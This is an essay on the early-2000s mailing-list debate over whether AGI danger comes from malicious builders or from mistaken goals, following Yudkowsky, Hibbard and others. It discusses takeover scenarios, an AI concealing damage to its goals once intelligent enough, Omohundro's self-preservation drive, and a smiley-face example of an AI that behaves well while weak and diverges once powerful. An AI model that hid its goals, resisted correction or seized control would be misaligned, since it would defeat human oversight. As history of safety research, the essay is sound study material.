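# Would anyone build AI with harmful goals on purpose? The early AI-safety debate and what followed

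## The question, the people and the terms

Some people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence mainly fear builders who want to do harm, such as armies, greedy companies or fanatics. Others think such builders are rare and worry more about well-meaning ones who make a mistake when giving the machine its goal.

The two sides debated this question in the 2000s, mostly by email. They were arguing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people can do, which did not yet exist. The answer mattered because it affected how to prevent harm. If the danger comes from people with bad intentions, it makes sense to monitor who builds AI and restrain them by law. Such laws would miss most of the danger if it comes from mistakes, and someone would have to work out how to give a machine a goal safely before anyone builds one.

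Both fears predate the argument, and *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by Luke Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog, 2012), includes examples of each in a timeline of early ideas. In Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines directed to serve people and guard them from harm do so by meddling in every part of life and lobotomising anyone who resists. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers. In the same year, a writer named Cade argued that somebody would eventually build such a machine because a nation led by one would quickly rise to world domination.

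### Four meanings of "harmful goal"

The phrase "an AI with harmful goals" can mean four things, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

A goal is explicitly harmful when the person who gives it to an AI knowingly states harm as the aim. A hostile goal is to harm particular people, as when a general orders a system to find and kill enemy soldiers. An omnicidal goal is to kill everyone, as when a doomsday sect instructs an AI to wipe out the human species.

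A selfish goal serves the AI's owner at other people's expense, though harming them is not the aim. For example, a company might tell its AI to raise profits, and the AI does so by cheating customers. A goal is misspecified when the builder intends something harmless or good but the machine ends up with a different goal. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, discussed an example that sceptics liked to raise, in which someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture in mathematics, and the AI converts the whole solar system into computing hardware for the job, exterminating humanity in the process.

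These labels describe what the builder asked for, not how many people die, and a misspecified goal can kill as many as an omnicidal one. The categories also overlap a little, since an owner who asks for profit may specify the goal badly and ruin the company along with its customers. Later writers mostly speak of "misuse" (harm that a person intends) and "accident" (harm that nobody intends), and the selfish goal doesn't obviously fit either term.

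"Nobody would do that" is a strong reply to the idea that someone would build AI to kill everyone. The builder and the builder's family would die too, and nobody would be left to rob or rule. Such a builder could exist, but few people would both want everyone dead and have the money and talent of a leading laboratory.

This reply hardly works against the hostile case. States employ people to design weapons and other people to use them. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, the science journalist Ronald Bailey (2007) counted 262 million violent deaths in the twentieth century and attributed most of them to governments using what he called "pretty crude technologies". Selfish goals are even more common. Bailey also reported a remark by the economist Robin Hanson that people already live with superhuman psychopaths, namely modern corporations, and are not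 all dead. The remark makes selfish goals look ordinary, but also survivable.

Different meanings of "harmful goals" also drew different answers. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, warned against trusting the good intentions of individuals. Yudkowsky (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that few people want to destroy the world. That may well be true, but it covers only omnicidal goals. Hibbard also expected corporations to build AIs that valued profit, and governments to build AIs that valued political and military power, which are selfish and hostile goals. Yudkowsky called such aims "small and mean" and argued that anyone who tried to build them into an AI was a threat through ignorance, because they lacked the understanding needed to avoid destroying the world. That argument depended on how he expected AI to develop.

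### The places and the people

The oldest of the venues was the extropians mailing list, whose members discussed cryonics, nanotechnology and other ways to overcome the ordinary limits of human life. Muehlhauser dates its launch to 1991, and it later became extropy-chat. The list was large for its time. The archive first loaded into *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* held about 130,000 messages, written by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. AI was one of their many subjects, which ranged from Mars to morality.

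SL4, short for "Shock Level 4", was a narrower list. One participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Eliezer Yudkowsky split it off from the extropians so that people could talk coherently about the most startling future technologies. LessWrong's *history of less wrong* dates its start to around 2001. AGI was the main topic, and the participant remembers that one important question was whether it would be safe or dangerous by default, to which Yudkowsky answered that it would be dangerous. A third list, called the AGI list, drew people interested in building such systems.

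The lists overlapped heavily. In June 2006, Yudkowsky sent one message, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), to SL4, extropy-chat, the AGI list and the transhumanist list wta-talk. By the end of the decade, much of the discussion had moved to blogs, first to Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky and Hanson both wrote, and then to Less Wrong, a site for "refining the art of human rationality" that opened in 2009.

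Yudkowsky was a co-founder and research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. He was trying to design a goal system that would stay benevolent as an AI rewrote itself. Bill Hibbard worked at the Space Science and Engineering Center in Madison, Wisconsin. He had written a book on safe AI, and he wanted machines to learn from human happiness as they read it in faces, voices and body language, under government inspection. (Tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine just as well, Yudkowsky objected, in a passage that Hibbard quoted back to him in May 2003.)

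Ben Goertzel was building AI as well as writing about it. In 2001 he was chief technology officer of a company called Webmind and supplied a line of praise for *Creating Friendly AI*. By 2007 he was at Novamente, where Bailey reported that he was working on self-improving characters that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life would play with and teach like babies or pets. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, studied what self-improving machines would do if they behaved as perfectly rational economic agents. He told the 2007 Singularity Summit, a conference convened by SIAI, that they would show four drives, towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. The drive to acquire resources could put them in dangerous competition with people, even without any malice.

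Russell Wallace, who posted on extropy-chat and considered himself to have expertise in the field, expected AGI to grow out of ordinary software as an extension of the human mind. Richard Loosemore came to the subject from cognitive science and doubted the account of machine motivation behind the predictions of disaster.

### Friendly AI and the hard takeoff

"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term. He defined it in *Creating Friendly AI* as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition depends on what the machine does, whatever its inner workings or its builder's intentions. So "unFriendly AI" covers both a weapon that an enemy built on purpose and a well-meant project that went wrong, and all four kinds of harmful goal can produce it. The word was perhaps an unfortunate choice for someone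 who mostly feared mistakes, because "unfriendly" ordinarily suggests ill will.

A finished Friendly AI, as Yudkowsky described it, would be independent of its programmers rather than obedient to them. It would refuse any request from them that it would refuse from another person, so its owner could not turn it against other people. That is some reassurance about owners, but only about those who agree to build a machine that can refuse them.

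The other idea that shaped the whole dispute was the hard takeoff, which Yudkowsky's glossary defines as a rise from human-level intelligence, or less, to something far beyond it "over the course of days or hours". MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* describes the mechanism as a feedback loop. In this loop, people design a machine that is better than they are at designing AI. The machine uses that skill to improve itself, which makes it better still at designing AI, and the process repeats.

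If this happens, the first system to enter the loop would pass every rival within days, leaving no time for a competitor to finish a safer design or for a legislature to act. Nobody could count on the machine to correct its own goals either. Yudkowsky compared a Friendly AI to Gandhi, who was free to become evil but had no reason to, because he cared about the people who would have suffered. By the same reasoning, a machine with a bad goal would have no reason to replace it with a good one. The outcome would then depend on what the first builder wanted and whether that builder had the skill to put it into the machine.

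A hard takeoff alone is no reason to fear mistakes more than malice. A first builder who wanted everyone dead, and who knew how to give an AI that goal, would be as lethal as one who made a mistake. Yudkowsky ranked mistakes as the greater danger because he also thought that reliably giving an AI any chosen goal was so difficult that hardly anyone with petty or vicious aims would master it. He took a different view of nanotechnology, machinery built to atomic precision. He thought runaway accidents with it were fairly easy to prevent and told readers to worry more about deliberate weapons. His ranking for AI therefore rested mainly on doubts about people's ability to control what they built, rather than on trust in their motives.

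Hibbard expected a slower takeoff. In Hibbard (2003), *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, he allowed for years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and any explosive growth, and he thought the first machines themselves might be decades away. The public would then have time to notice, whistleblowers to speak out and governments to regulate. Meanwhile, many AIs would be working for many different owners, whose aims would matter every day. Goertzel, whom Hibbard quoted, called the disagreement over speed the key division in the debate. He forecast a "semi-hard takeoff" himself and did not find that prospect very reassuring.

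To a degree, then, the two sides were discussing different kinds of AI. Yudkowsky came close to saying so in his 2003 reply. He wrote that programs that belonged to powerful organisations and had large social effects, but could not rapidly improve themselves, were "not the kind of AI I worry about", and that he might leave quarrels over them to ordinary politics. Hibbard was worried about those programs too. The speed of takeoff stayed in dispute for years. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it in essays, with Yudkowsky writing about recursive self-improvement and Hanson raising doubts.

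### Two accusations of a strawman

A strawman is a weak version of an opponent's view that someone attacks instead of the real one. In this debate, each side accused the other of attacking strawmen.

Critics said that safety researchers were afraid of film villains. Wallace (2007), in *Unfrendly AI is a mistaken idea*, argued that the contrast between Friendly and unFriendly AI rested on anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in nonhuman things. He considered whether an AGI would be Friendly about as relevant as whether it would have a beard, and wrote that people who tried to imagine AGI kept portraying "metal men with human psychology".

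Safety researchers replied that they had never believed in the film villain and that critics had wrongly attributed the belief to them. As evidence, they could cite *Creating Friendly AI*, which six years before Wallace's message had used the label "Evil Hollywood AIs" for the machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator 2*, called those films "all wrong from an AI standpoint", and coined the term "adversarial attitude" for the expectation that AIs will behave like hostile humans. The best-known statement of the reply came later, from Yudkowsky, and the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reproduced it in order to answer it. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI need not hate anyone to hurt them, since a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips can use the atoms in a human body.

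Both accusations bear on who builds the machine. If a machine hates people, either it developed human-like resentments unprompted or a person put the hostility there. Yudkowsky and Wallace both thought the first idea was confused, but rejecting it doesn't rule out the second. Wallace's own view makes the second possibility more pressing. He held that intelligence exists only in the context of a job and that humans supply the jobs, which rules out a machine with a will of its own but not a person who gives it a harmful job.

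It was hard to show that either accusation was fair, partly because people couldn't agree on where SIAI had stated its case. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel complained that he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument, so anyone who wanted one had to construct it. Critics who did so could always be told that the argument they had constructed wasn't SIAI's.

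### The surviving record

The surviving record of this debate is a partial archive of emails and blog comments, most of them by a few dozen people. The subscribers agreed to keep the earliest extropian messages private. Muehlhauser said the public archive begins in 1998, then conceded that he was probably wrong when another reader found messages from 1996 and 1997. Hibbard kept his exchanges with SIAI on his own web pages, with commentary accusing SIAI of contempt for the democratic process. *My Recollection* admits that its author no longer remembers parts of the story clearly.

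SL4 was also a filtered sample. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with moderators and a preference for advanced subjects over the basics. Newcomers who wanted to ask about terrorists or dictators may have found little welcome there, though nobody now knows how often that happened. The SL4 chat room was advertised as having "a dozen or more people" at any hour, while about 600 attended the 2007 summit, so many more people were listening than writing, and the listeners left no messages. The archives are good evidence of who made an argument, when they made it, and how an opponent answered, but they cannot show what share of AI researchers, or even of the lists' subscribers, feared the malicious builder more than the careless one.

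## 2000 to 2003: the first exchanges about builders who mean harm

In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. He argued for "relinquishment", a decision not to develop certain dangerous technologies, including AI. Hibbard (2003) noted in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that even Joy doubted a ban on AI would hold, because people would want the benefits.

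Yudkowsky replied in *Creating Friendly AI* that relinquishment was impossible, because growing computing power would bring AI within reach of disobedient nations, then of disobedient factions, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". If governments outlawed AI research, he expected the most advanced project to belong to a fringe group, a rogue state or some similar faction. He thought such builders would be negligent, caring less about Friendliness than the researchers they replaced, whereas most people would suspect them of wanting to do harm.

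The philosopher Nick Bostrom used similar language in "Existential Risks" (2002), a catalogue of ways humanity could die out or permanently lose its potential. His category of sudden extinctions, which he called "Bangs", includes both accidents and deliberate destruction. The edition of *Creating Friendly AI* that MIRI distributes cites the list, and Yudkowsky reports that AI ranked fourth of eleven by probability, under the name "badly programmed superintelligence". That name covers a builder's mistake but not a superintelligence that someone competently programmed to kill.

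### The case against treating an AI as an enemy

*Creating Friendly AI* argues at length against expecting a machine to rebel. Evolution shaped resentment, selfishness and the urge to overthrow a chief over millions of years of tribal life, and Yudkowsky held that such complicated traits do not turn up in source code by themselves. Someone could conceivably recreate the conditions that gave humans their self-serving beliefs, but he thought this would take recklessness "far above and beyond the call of mad science". He added that he wished he could honestly say nobody would be that silly. The book therefore does consider a person who deliberately builds an adversary, but it portrays that person as foolish.

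Yudkowsky also thought that fear of rebellion led programmers into bad designs. In old stories about wishes, a resentful djinn twists the words of a command, or a golem obeys them without understanding what its master meant. Programmers who worry about the djinn add prohibitions, then more prohibitions to protect those, until every gain in the machine's ability looks like a threat. Yudkowsky wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost". He wanted programmers to give the AI the understanding that lets a person cross a street without paving it over.

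The argument offers little reassurance about builders who mean harm. Even a machine without resentment has no objection to hurting its owner's victims, unless somebody has succeeded in making it Friendly.

The "non-malicious mistake" described in the book is made by the AI, which has a sound goal but fails to achieve it because it gets a fact wrong or doesn't foresee side effects. Yudkowsky counted these among the least frightening failures, because an AI that still had the right goal would notice the damage and correct the cause. The exception was a mistake that wrecked a young AI's goal system and went unnoticed until the AI was intelligent enough to hide the damage. A builder's misspecified goal is a different problem, because an AI that learns from its errors gets better at pursuing whatever goal it has, including a wrong one.

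The book does discuss malice in a world with many superintelligences, where Yudkowsky thought a rare bad actor was enough to ruin everything. If everybody could found a community run by their own AI, he expected most to be good, but sooner or later one would attack the others. In another, a ruling class might torture the inhabitants behind defences nobody could break. He preferred a single Friendly AI that would underlie all the communities and step in to prevent such things.

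### Military AI, June 2002

An army is the clearest example of an organisation that might give an AI a hostile goal, and members of the SL4 mailing list discussed this case in the summer of 2002. In *Military Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that it would be nice to call military development too dangerous to consider, but that his theory did not support the claim. He sided with another participant, Stephen Reed, and argued that a researcher who could work for the military in good conscience could build a Friendly AI that advised commanders or even controlled a weapon directly.

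Yudkowsky's argument depended on the researcher sincerely believing what he told the AI. Killing for apparently good reasons might corrupt a human being, but under that condition Yudkowsky could see no way for it to corrupt a Friendly AI. An AI that had fought in an unjust war should say "Oops" when it grew up and get over it. He extended the argument to a researcher who admits to the AI that the war is unjust but tells it to fight anyway to keep the funding coming, because the AI will later save more lives than it took. He wrote that only a very alien mind could accept that without moral after-effects, and that an AI would be that alien.

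He feared the commanders. He imagined SIAI selling small AIs that targeted advertisements, and one of them refusing to promote cigarettes. SIAI would refund the customer and hold "an enormous celebration", because the AI had begun to correct its programmers' morals. But an army whose AI refused to fight would probably override it, give it rationalisations for the war, or alter it directly. Any of these could cripple the parts of the system meant to correct its moral errors. He also suspected that if two copies of a Friendly AI served on opposite sides and could talk, at least one would stop fighting. A soldier might do the same out of conscience, but generals do not expect it of a weapon. If someone who knew the military said that a general could never accept this, he would consider that a strong reason not to build a self-improving AI with weapons funding.

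Yudkowsky was asking how war would affect the AI. He considered the people the weapon would be used against only as a matter for the researcher's conscience, so his finding of "no inherent danger" is a narrow one. His fear of commanders applies more widely. He accepted that the people who fund a project may overrule the people who understand it, and he said this could also happen in business, wherever developers answer to an authority with other priorities. Hibbard based his case on much the same observation a year later.

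### Hibbard's case, May 2003

Hibbard posted a critique of SIAI's guidelines to SL4 and the AGI list on 9 May 2003. In it, he explained how the aims of corporations and governments, profit and power, would get into their AIs despite the researchers' wishes.

Hibbard thought the breakthroughs would come from individuals, many of whom would want to serve humanity. But they would publish their ideas, sell them, or do the work as employees. A government might also seize the research and forbid publication, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would then run on five-billion-dollar computers rather than the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks, and the owners of the big computers would choose the AIs' values. He thought the dangerous systems would be those able to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people.

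He argued that only a strong public movement could force such owners to protect everyone's interests, through an agency that monitored AI development and enforced rules like those for cars, household chemicals and pollution. He also complained that SIAI's guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous definitions, so a wealthy organisation could follow the guidelines to the letter while defining the words to suit itself.

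In this account, organisations can cause harm simply by pursuing their existing goals with much more powerful means, even if none of them wants harm for its own sake.

### Yudkowsky's reply, premise by premise

Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered within hours. (Most of the messages that followed carry the same subject line, so only their dates tell them apart.) His reply can be set out as five premises:

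1. Few people want to destroy the world on purpose.
2. Giving an AI a chosen set of values is very hard, and anyone who can do it can also give the AI values that fairly represent humanity.
3. People who have mastered that skill would not use it for something "small and mean", such as profit or military power.
4. Builders without the skill will not get what they ask for, because the AI will not hear what they thought they had said.
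5. Such builders may still produce a working AI, if they have enough computing power to succeed without understanding it.

The danger therefore comes from people who do not know what they are doing. Those who fight over an AI's values are fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

The first premise covers only omnicidal goals. Even if few builders have such goals, something still has to stop those few, because one is enough to cause disaster if a hard takeoff gives the first AI control of everything. Yudkowsky himself made this point about a single builder with the ace of spades.

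The next premise moves from what a skilled builder *could* do to what that builder *would* do. Yudkowsky gave two reasons for this step. The first was that a fair, species-wide method of choosing values would leave nobody with anything to fight over. The second was that anyone able to build a Friendly AI would deeply understand the Prisoner's Dilemma and so would nearly always find a way to cooperate. In this standard game theory problem, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The second reason is less convincing in a hard takeoff. People cooperate in such dilemmas partly because others can reward or punish them, and a builder whose AI has just passed every rival no longer needs anyone's help or fears anyone's revenge.

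The argument that skill filters out malice rests mainly on the third premise. Yudkowsky defended it by saying that the work meant creating a mind that embodied "the full human understanding of morality", and that he found it hard to believe that a person capable of learning that art would put it to petty use. But a person can understand morality without being moved by it. A swindler, for example, may understand people's scruples very well. Hibbard had also just pointed out that the person with the skill need not be the person who chooses the goal. Yudkowsky replied that SIAI was a nonprofit and that he was "not for sale at any price", but that promise covered only one researcher, and his own message on military AI had described researchers under orders.

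A company might also try to avoid the difficulty by installing something much simpler than human morality, such as a desire for profit. Yudkowsky answered that this would fail, and his answer depended mostly on the fourth premise. If he was right about how hard goals are to install, a general who orders victory gets a catastrophe that kills his own side too, and a company that orders profit loses its customers and shareholders along with everyone else. Such builders have a strong reason to hold back if they believe the premise.

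A builder who wants everyone dead has no such reason, because on Yudkowsky's view an AI with botched goals is likely to kill everyone anyway. The argument therefore relies on omnicidal people being rare when the builder is a fanatic, and on goals being hard to install when the builder is a company or an army. The two claims together make a better case than either does alone, but neither man had evidence in 2003 that goals are hard to install. Tests of how easily people can install goals in working systems came only two decades later.

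Yudkowsky and Hibbard came closest to agreeing on the premise about computing power. Both thought the largest computers were the most dangerous, Hibbard because of who would own them and Yudkowsky because they let people build things they did not understand. Yudkowsky had argued in *Creating Friendly AI* that the talent needed to build an AI falls as computers improve, until "any good hacker" could manage it, while the talent needed to make one Friendly stays about the same. More people would then make mistakes, and more people with bad aims would be able to build an AI when it had previously been too hard for them.

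Yudkowsky's view that mistakes were the larger danger depended much more on goals being hard to install than on the good character of those who could install them, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 1,000 groups could build a powerful AI, that 10 of them mean harm, and that 100 can reliably install a chosen goal. Even if the skilled groups are no kinder than the rest, only about one group both means harm and can carry it out as planned, while 900 are liable to blunder. Now suppose that 300 of the groups have the selfish or hostile aims that Hibbard described, and that 800 have the skill. About 240 groups can then install such an aim, and only 200 are liable to blunder.

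He had few ideas for stopping a builder who would not listen. He could imagine rules simple enough for someone without real understanding to follow safely, but said he could not write them. He wrote "No way. Not a chance" about enforcing Friendly AI on someone actually opposed to it.

### Six differences over what AI would be

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's politics followed from a different understanding of the technology. He listed six beliefs he attributed to Hibbard and rejected all of them. On 11 May Hibbard (2003), again in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, went through the list and denied holding many of the beliefs.

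| Belief that Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term". Intelligence means understanding the long-term effects of behaviour. |
| An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has roughly the same theory and kind of AI. | Power depends on computing and on efficient algorithms, and powerful organisations will be able to get the essential algorithms. |
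| There is no self-improving AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI. Everyone's systems improve at about the same rate. | He asked where this came from, and pointed to his book's treatment of how to train young AIs and how AI would evolve. |
| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, and AI morality is an easy problem. | He never said that building safe AI was easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | Officials already regulate nuclear plants. It will not be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe. |
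| Officials can understand the choices that matter, and conflicts of interest over them matter more than differences in the builders' competence. | AIs built for profit may empower their owners at everyone else's expense, and AIs built for military victory may kill many people. |

The real disagreement is in the last row. Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended so much more on builders' competence than on their motives that there was nothing left worth voting on. Hibbard answered with two examples of motives that make a difference. His examples are convincing if AIs do roughly what their owners intend, but otherwise a military AI may kill many people whether or not anyone wanted a victory.

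The argument soon turned to Hibbard's own remedy of giving AIs simple measures of human happiness as their starting values. Durant Schoon, a list member who defended Yudkowsky's approach, replied on 14 May in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Schoon, 2003). He thought an AI that followed these values without understanding their purpose might fill everyone with tiny machines that kept them blissful. He argued that understanding would protect against malice as well as mistakes, because an AI that knew *why* it held its values could rebuild them if "value hackers" tampered with them.

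Hibbard replied on 16 May 2003 that an intelligent AI would learn that drugs do not make people happy in the long term. He also denied that an AI could work out good values from understanding alone, because judging between values requires a prior value. He then said, more clearly than anyone had so far, that the two sides disagreed about "the greatest source of that danger". He thought SIAI was so afraid of making an error in defining the AI's basic values that it left them vague, and that powerful people would exploit the vagueness.

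Each man saw the other's safeguard as a way of causing the disaster. Writing precise values into law would stop an owner from slipping in selfish ones, but if the legislators chose badly, every law-abiding project would have to install the same misspecified goal. Three years later, Yudkowsky (2006) was still defending his criticism of the happiness proposal in *Two draft papers*.

### The speed of takeoff and three policies

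By late May the discussion had split into many threads, and on the 26th Hibbard tried to gather them together. He expected a slow takeoff because, in his view, no research programme had made real progress on "grounding", the problem of connecting symbols to experience. A machine cannot reason intelligently about horses, he wrote, unless it connects the word to their sight, sound, smell and touch. Even after a breakthrough, he thought, a machine would need long experience to learn fine judgements of value, and a more powerful mind might need more, as higher animals generally take longer to mature than lower ones.

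He accepted that if a takeoff came too fast for the public to react, regulation would come too late. If there was time, he saw three choices. Governments could prohibit AI, as Joy wanted, but no one could stop outlaw projects without halting technical progress worldwide. They could leave it unregulated, which he took to be the preference of SIAI and most SL4 members. He thought frightened voters would never accept that, and he put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0", without showing a calculation. Finally, they could allow AI and regulate it, but only after some project had achieved a breakthrough, because earlier rules would hinder harmless experiments.

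One of his reasons doesn't fit fully on either side of the dispute. Even "generally well-meaning institutions", he wrote, might fatally compromise safety for "mildly selfish motives". A company that skips a test to save money doesn't want anybody hurt, but it hasn't simply misunderstood its task either. Yudkowsky's argument is hard to apply to such a builder, who may employ people with the necessary skill but give them too little time to use it.

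Hibbard was less persuasive about builders outside the law. He argued that outlaw projects in a regulated country would have to hide their computers and designers, and that a government effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project could outspend them. He called unregulated countries "a disturbing problem" and hoped that democracies, being richer, would create a safe AI first.

Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific rule, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the odds. He said no advocate of regulation had yet managed this. Hibbard drafted a rule in his message of 29 May 2003. Any machine that learned and could perform more than a set number of operations per second, which he guessed at 10^15, would have to have human happiness as its only initial value. Experts in human behaviour would train the software that recognised happiness. Mundane uses that could not become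 intelligent would be exempt.

He offered two ways to enforce it. The strict version reserved all such machines for a government project, required powerful chips to stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate, and used informers to find illegal teams. A milder version licensed private projects and placed inspectors inside their design teams. Treaties would ban military use of learning machines above the threshold, with an international body like the one that inspects nuclear programmes. The draft met the demand for a specific rule and showed how a state might detect a large project, but it did not settle Yudkowsky's main objection, which concerned whether the compulsory goal was safe.

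Hibbard also listed some "wild cards" that could upset any plan. In one, Saddam Hussein spends four truckloads of hundred-dollar bills on a million PlayStation 2 consoles and a team of brilliant AI designers, and sets them to work in a remote province of Kazakhstan. Hibbard admitted that no regulation could cover every such contingency. Yudkowsky had no rule for such a builder either, and relied on Friendly AI arriving first.

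## 2006 to 2008: the argument that an AI catastrophe would be a mistake

On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky sent several mailing lists drafts of two chapters he had written for a book about disasters that could threaten all of humanity. He called the second chapter the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people who linked to *Creating Friendly AI* to link to it instead. The book's editors, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Cirkovic, published both chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008.

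Yudkowsky had already told Hibbard in 2003 that few people want to destroy the world. In the first chapter he gave a reason to believe this, and in the second he described how well-meaning people could destroy the world with AI.

### Villains need a world

Yudkowsky (2008) opened *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* by suggesting that "if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake". He reasoned that even "faceless corporations, meddling governments, reckless scientists, and other agents of doom" need the world to survive so that they can pursue profit, order or tenure. If extinction came slowly enough to allow "a moment of horrified realization", he expected the people responsible to be quite surprised at what they had done.

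This argument is better than the one from 2003 because it doesn't require anyone to be kind. Selfish people have as much reason as kind people to avoid destroying the planet.

In *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素* (2006), a Chinese translation of the August 2006 draft of the AI chapter, Yudkowsky connected this argument to AI. He argued that very few people would press a button if they clearly understood that it would cause a global catastrophe. But people can feel sure that a button does one thing when it does another, and he thought they felt sure about AI far too easily.

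Like the 2003 version, the argument works only against the goal of killing everyone. An army that needs the world to survive doesn't need its enemy to survive, and a company that needs customers doesn't need the people who live downstream of its factory. The argument doesn't even cover every existential catastrophe, as Yudkowsky used the term in the AI chapter. He took the definition from Bostrom, who included both the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent loss of a substantial part of its potential. A dictator whose AI kept him in power forever might well cause such a loss while still having a world to enjoy.

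"By mistake" is a broad phrase. Suppose a general orders an AI to destroy one country and it destroys all of them. Nobody wanted that, so it was a mistake, but a government could have prevented it by stopping the general. Critics later replied that people can also cause a disaster partly on purpose.

Most of the chapter reviews experiments on errors of judgement, and some suggest that people overrate malice. Participants in a 1978 study wrongly judged homicide to be a more frequent cause of death than diabetes or stomach cancer. In another experiment, business students due to travel to Bangkok would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip. Adding details to a story, such as a fanatic with a secret laboratory, makes it seem more likely, although each detail makes it less likely. Yudkowsky therefore preferred defences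 that would work whoever was behind an attack.

But not all the experiments support his side. The participants in the 1978 study also thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. And people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent events each have a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. So if many groups can build a powerful AI, the chance that at least one of them wants everyone dead may be uncomfortably high, even if each group is very unlikely to want that.

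### Technical failure and philosophical failure

In the AI chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, Yudkowsky divided failed attempts at Friendly AI into two rough categories. A technical failure occurs when the builder misunderstands the code, so the system doesn't work as the builder expects. A philosophical failure occurs when the builder tries to make the wrong thing, so that even success would help nobody. A project can fail in both ways. He thought the distinction wasn't sharp, because people often need deep technical understanding to work out what they want.

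Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure was communism. In the late nineteenth century, many honest and intelligent people supported it because they expected labourers to work shorter hours, earn more and be happier. He concluded that people who cause huge catastrophes "need not be evil, or even unusually stupid". He argued that people who blame every tragedy on evil correctly see that they are not evil themselves, and so conclude that they could never cause one.

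He then imagined a programmer who builds an AI to put a favourite political system into practice. The programmer values people's happiness and believes this system will make them happy, but he gives the AI only the goal of establishing the system. An AI that reasons well can correct its makers' factual errors. An AI built before Copernicus, for example, could still have discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun. But an AI whose goal is communism has no reason to give up communism when it learns that people are miserable under it. Yudkowsky called this "programming means instead of ends". He compared it to chess, where a programmer who wants a machine to play better than he does must give it the aim of winning and let it search for the moves.

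The example is a little awkward for Yudkowsky's argument. He noted that power corrupted the communists after the revolution and that "other motives came into play". Stalin's government ordered the deaths of a great many people, so those deaths were not a side effect of a badly chosen plan. The idealists' mistake gave people with hostile and selfish goals an opportunity, and they used it. The same could happen with an AI project if well-meaning researchers built the system and somebody else took it over, which is close to what Hibbard had feared in 2003.

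Yudkowsky introduced technical failure with a story about the US Army. Researchers wanted to spot camouflaged tanks with a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of empty forest, trained the network on half of each set, and tested it on the rest. It classified every test photograph correctly. When the Pentagon tried it on other photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

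Yudkowsky admitted in a footnote that the tank story might be apocryphal, since he could find no first-hand report, but he maintained that engineers must take such failures seriously when building and testing neural networks. He republished a version of the chapter as *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), with a reply by the philosopher Colin Allen, who remembered hearing the story more than 25 years earlier. Allen thought the two categories were hard to fault but gave no practical advice, like a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high".

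The categories also leave out anyone who isn't trying to build Friendly AI, because they only sort failed attempts to build it. Yet a technical failure can ruin an AI meant as a weapon just as easily as one meant to help people.

### The smiley faces, step by step

Yudkowsky's main example of technical failure was Hibbard's own proposal. In a 2001 article, Hibbard suggested that programmers first train simple machines to recognise human happiness, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky considered only facial expressions of happiness, and in an email of 12 June 2006 he described a small, imaginary set of training pictures.

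The programmers show the machine fifteen pictures. They mark the three of human smiles as positive and the other twelve, which show dogs, cats, boats and a car, as negative. The machine looks for a rule that gives the right answer for all fifteen. Both "a smiling human being" and "anything shaped like a smile" do.

| Picture | In the training set? | "A smiling human being" | "Anything shaped like a smile" |
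|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling person | Yes | Positive | Positive |
| Dog, cat, boat or car | Yes | Negative | Negative |
| Galaxy or nanofactory | No | Negative | Negative |
| Smiley face the size of a molecule | No | Negative | Positive |

The two rules give different answers only in the last row, which was not part of the machine's training. The programmers therefore can't tell from a perfect score on the fifteen pictures which rule the machine has learned.

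While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing things that please people, so it behaves well under either rule. The programmers see no reason to change anything. Later the machine becomes far more intelligent than they are and has its own nanotechnology, which it can use to make objects that nobody showed it in training.

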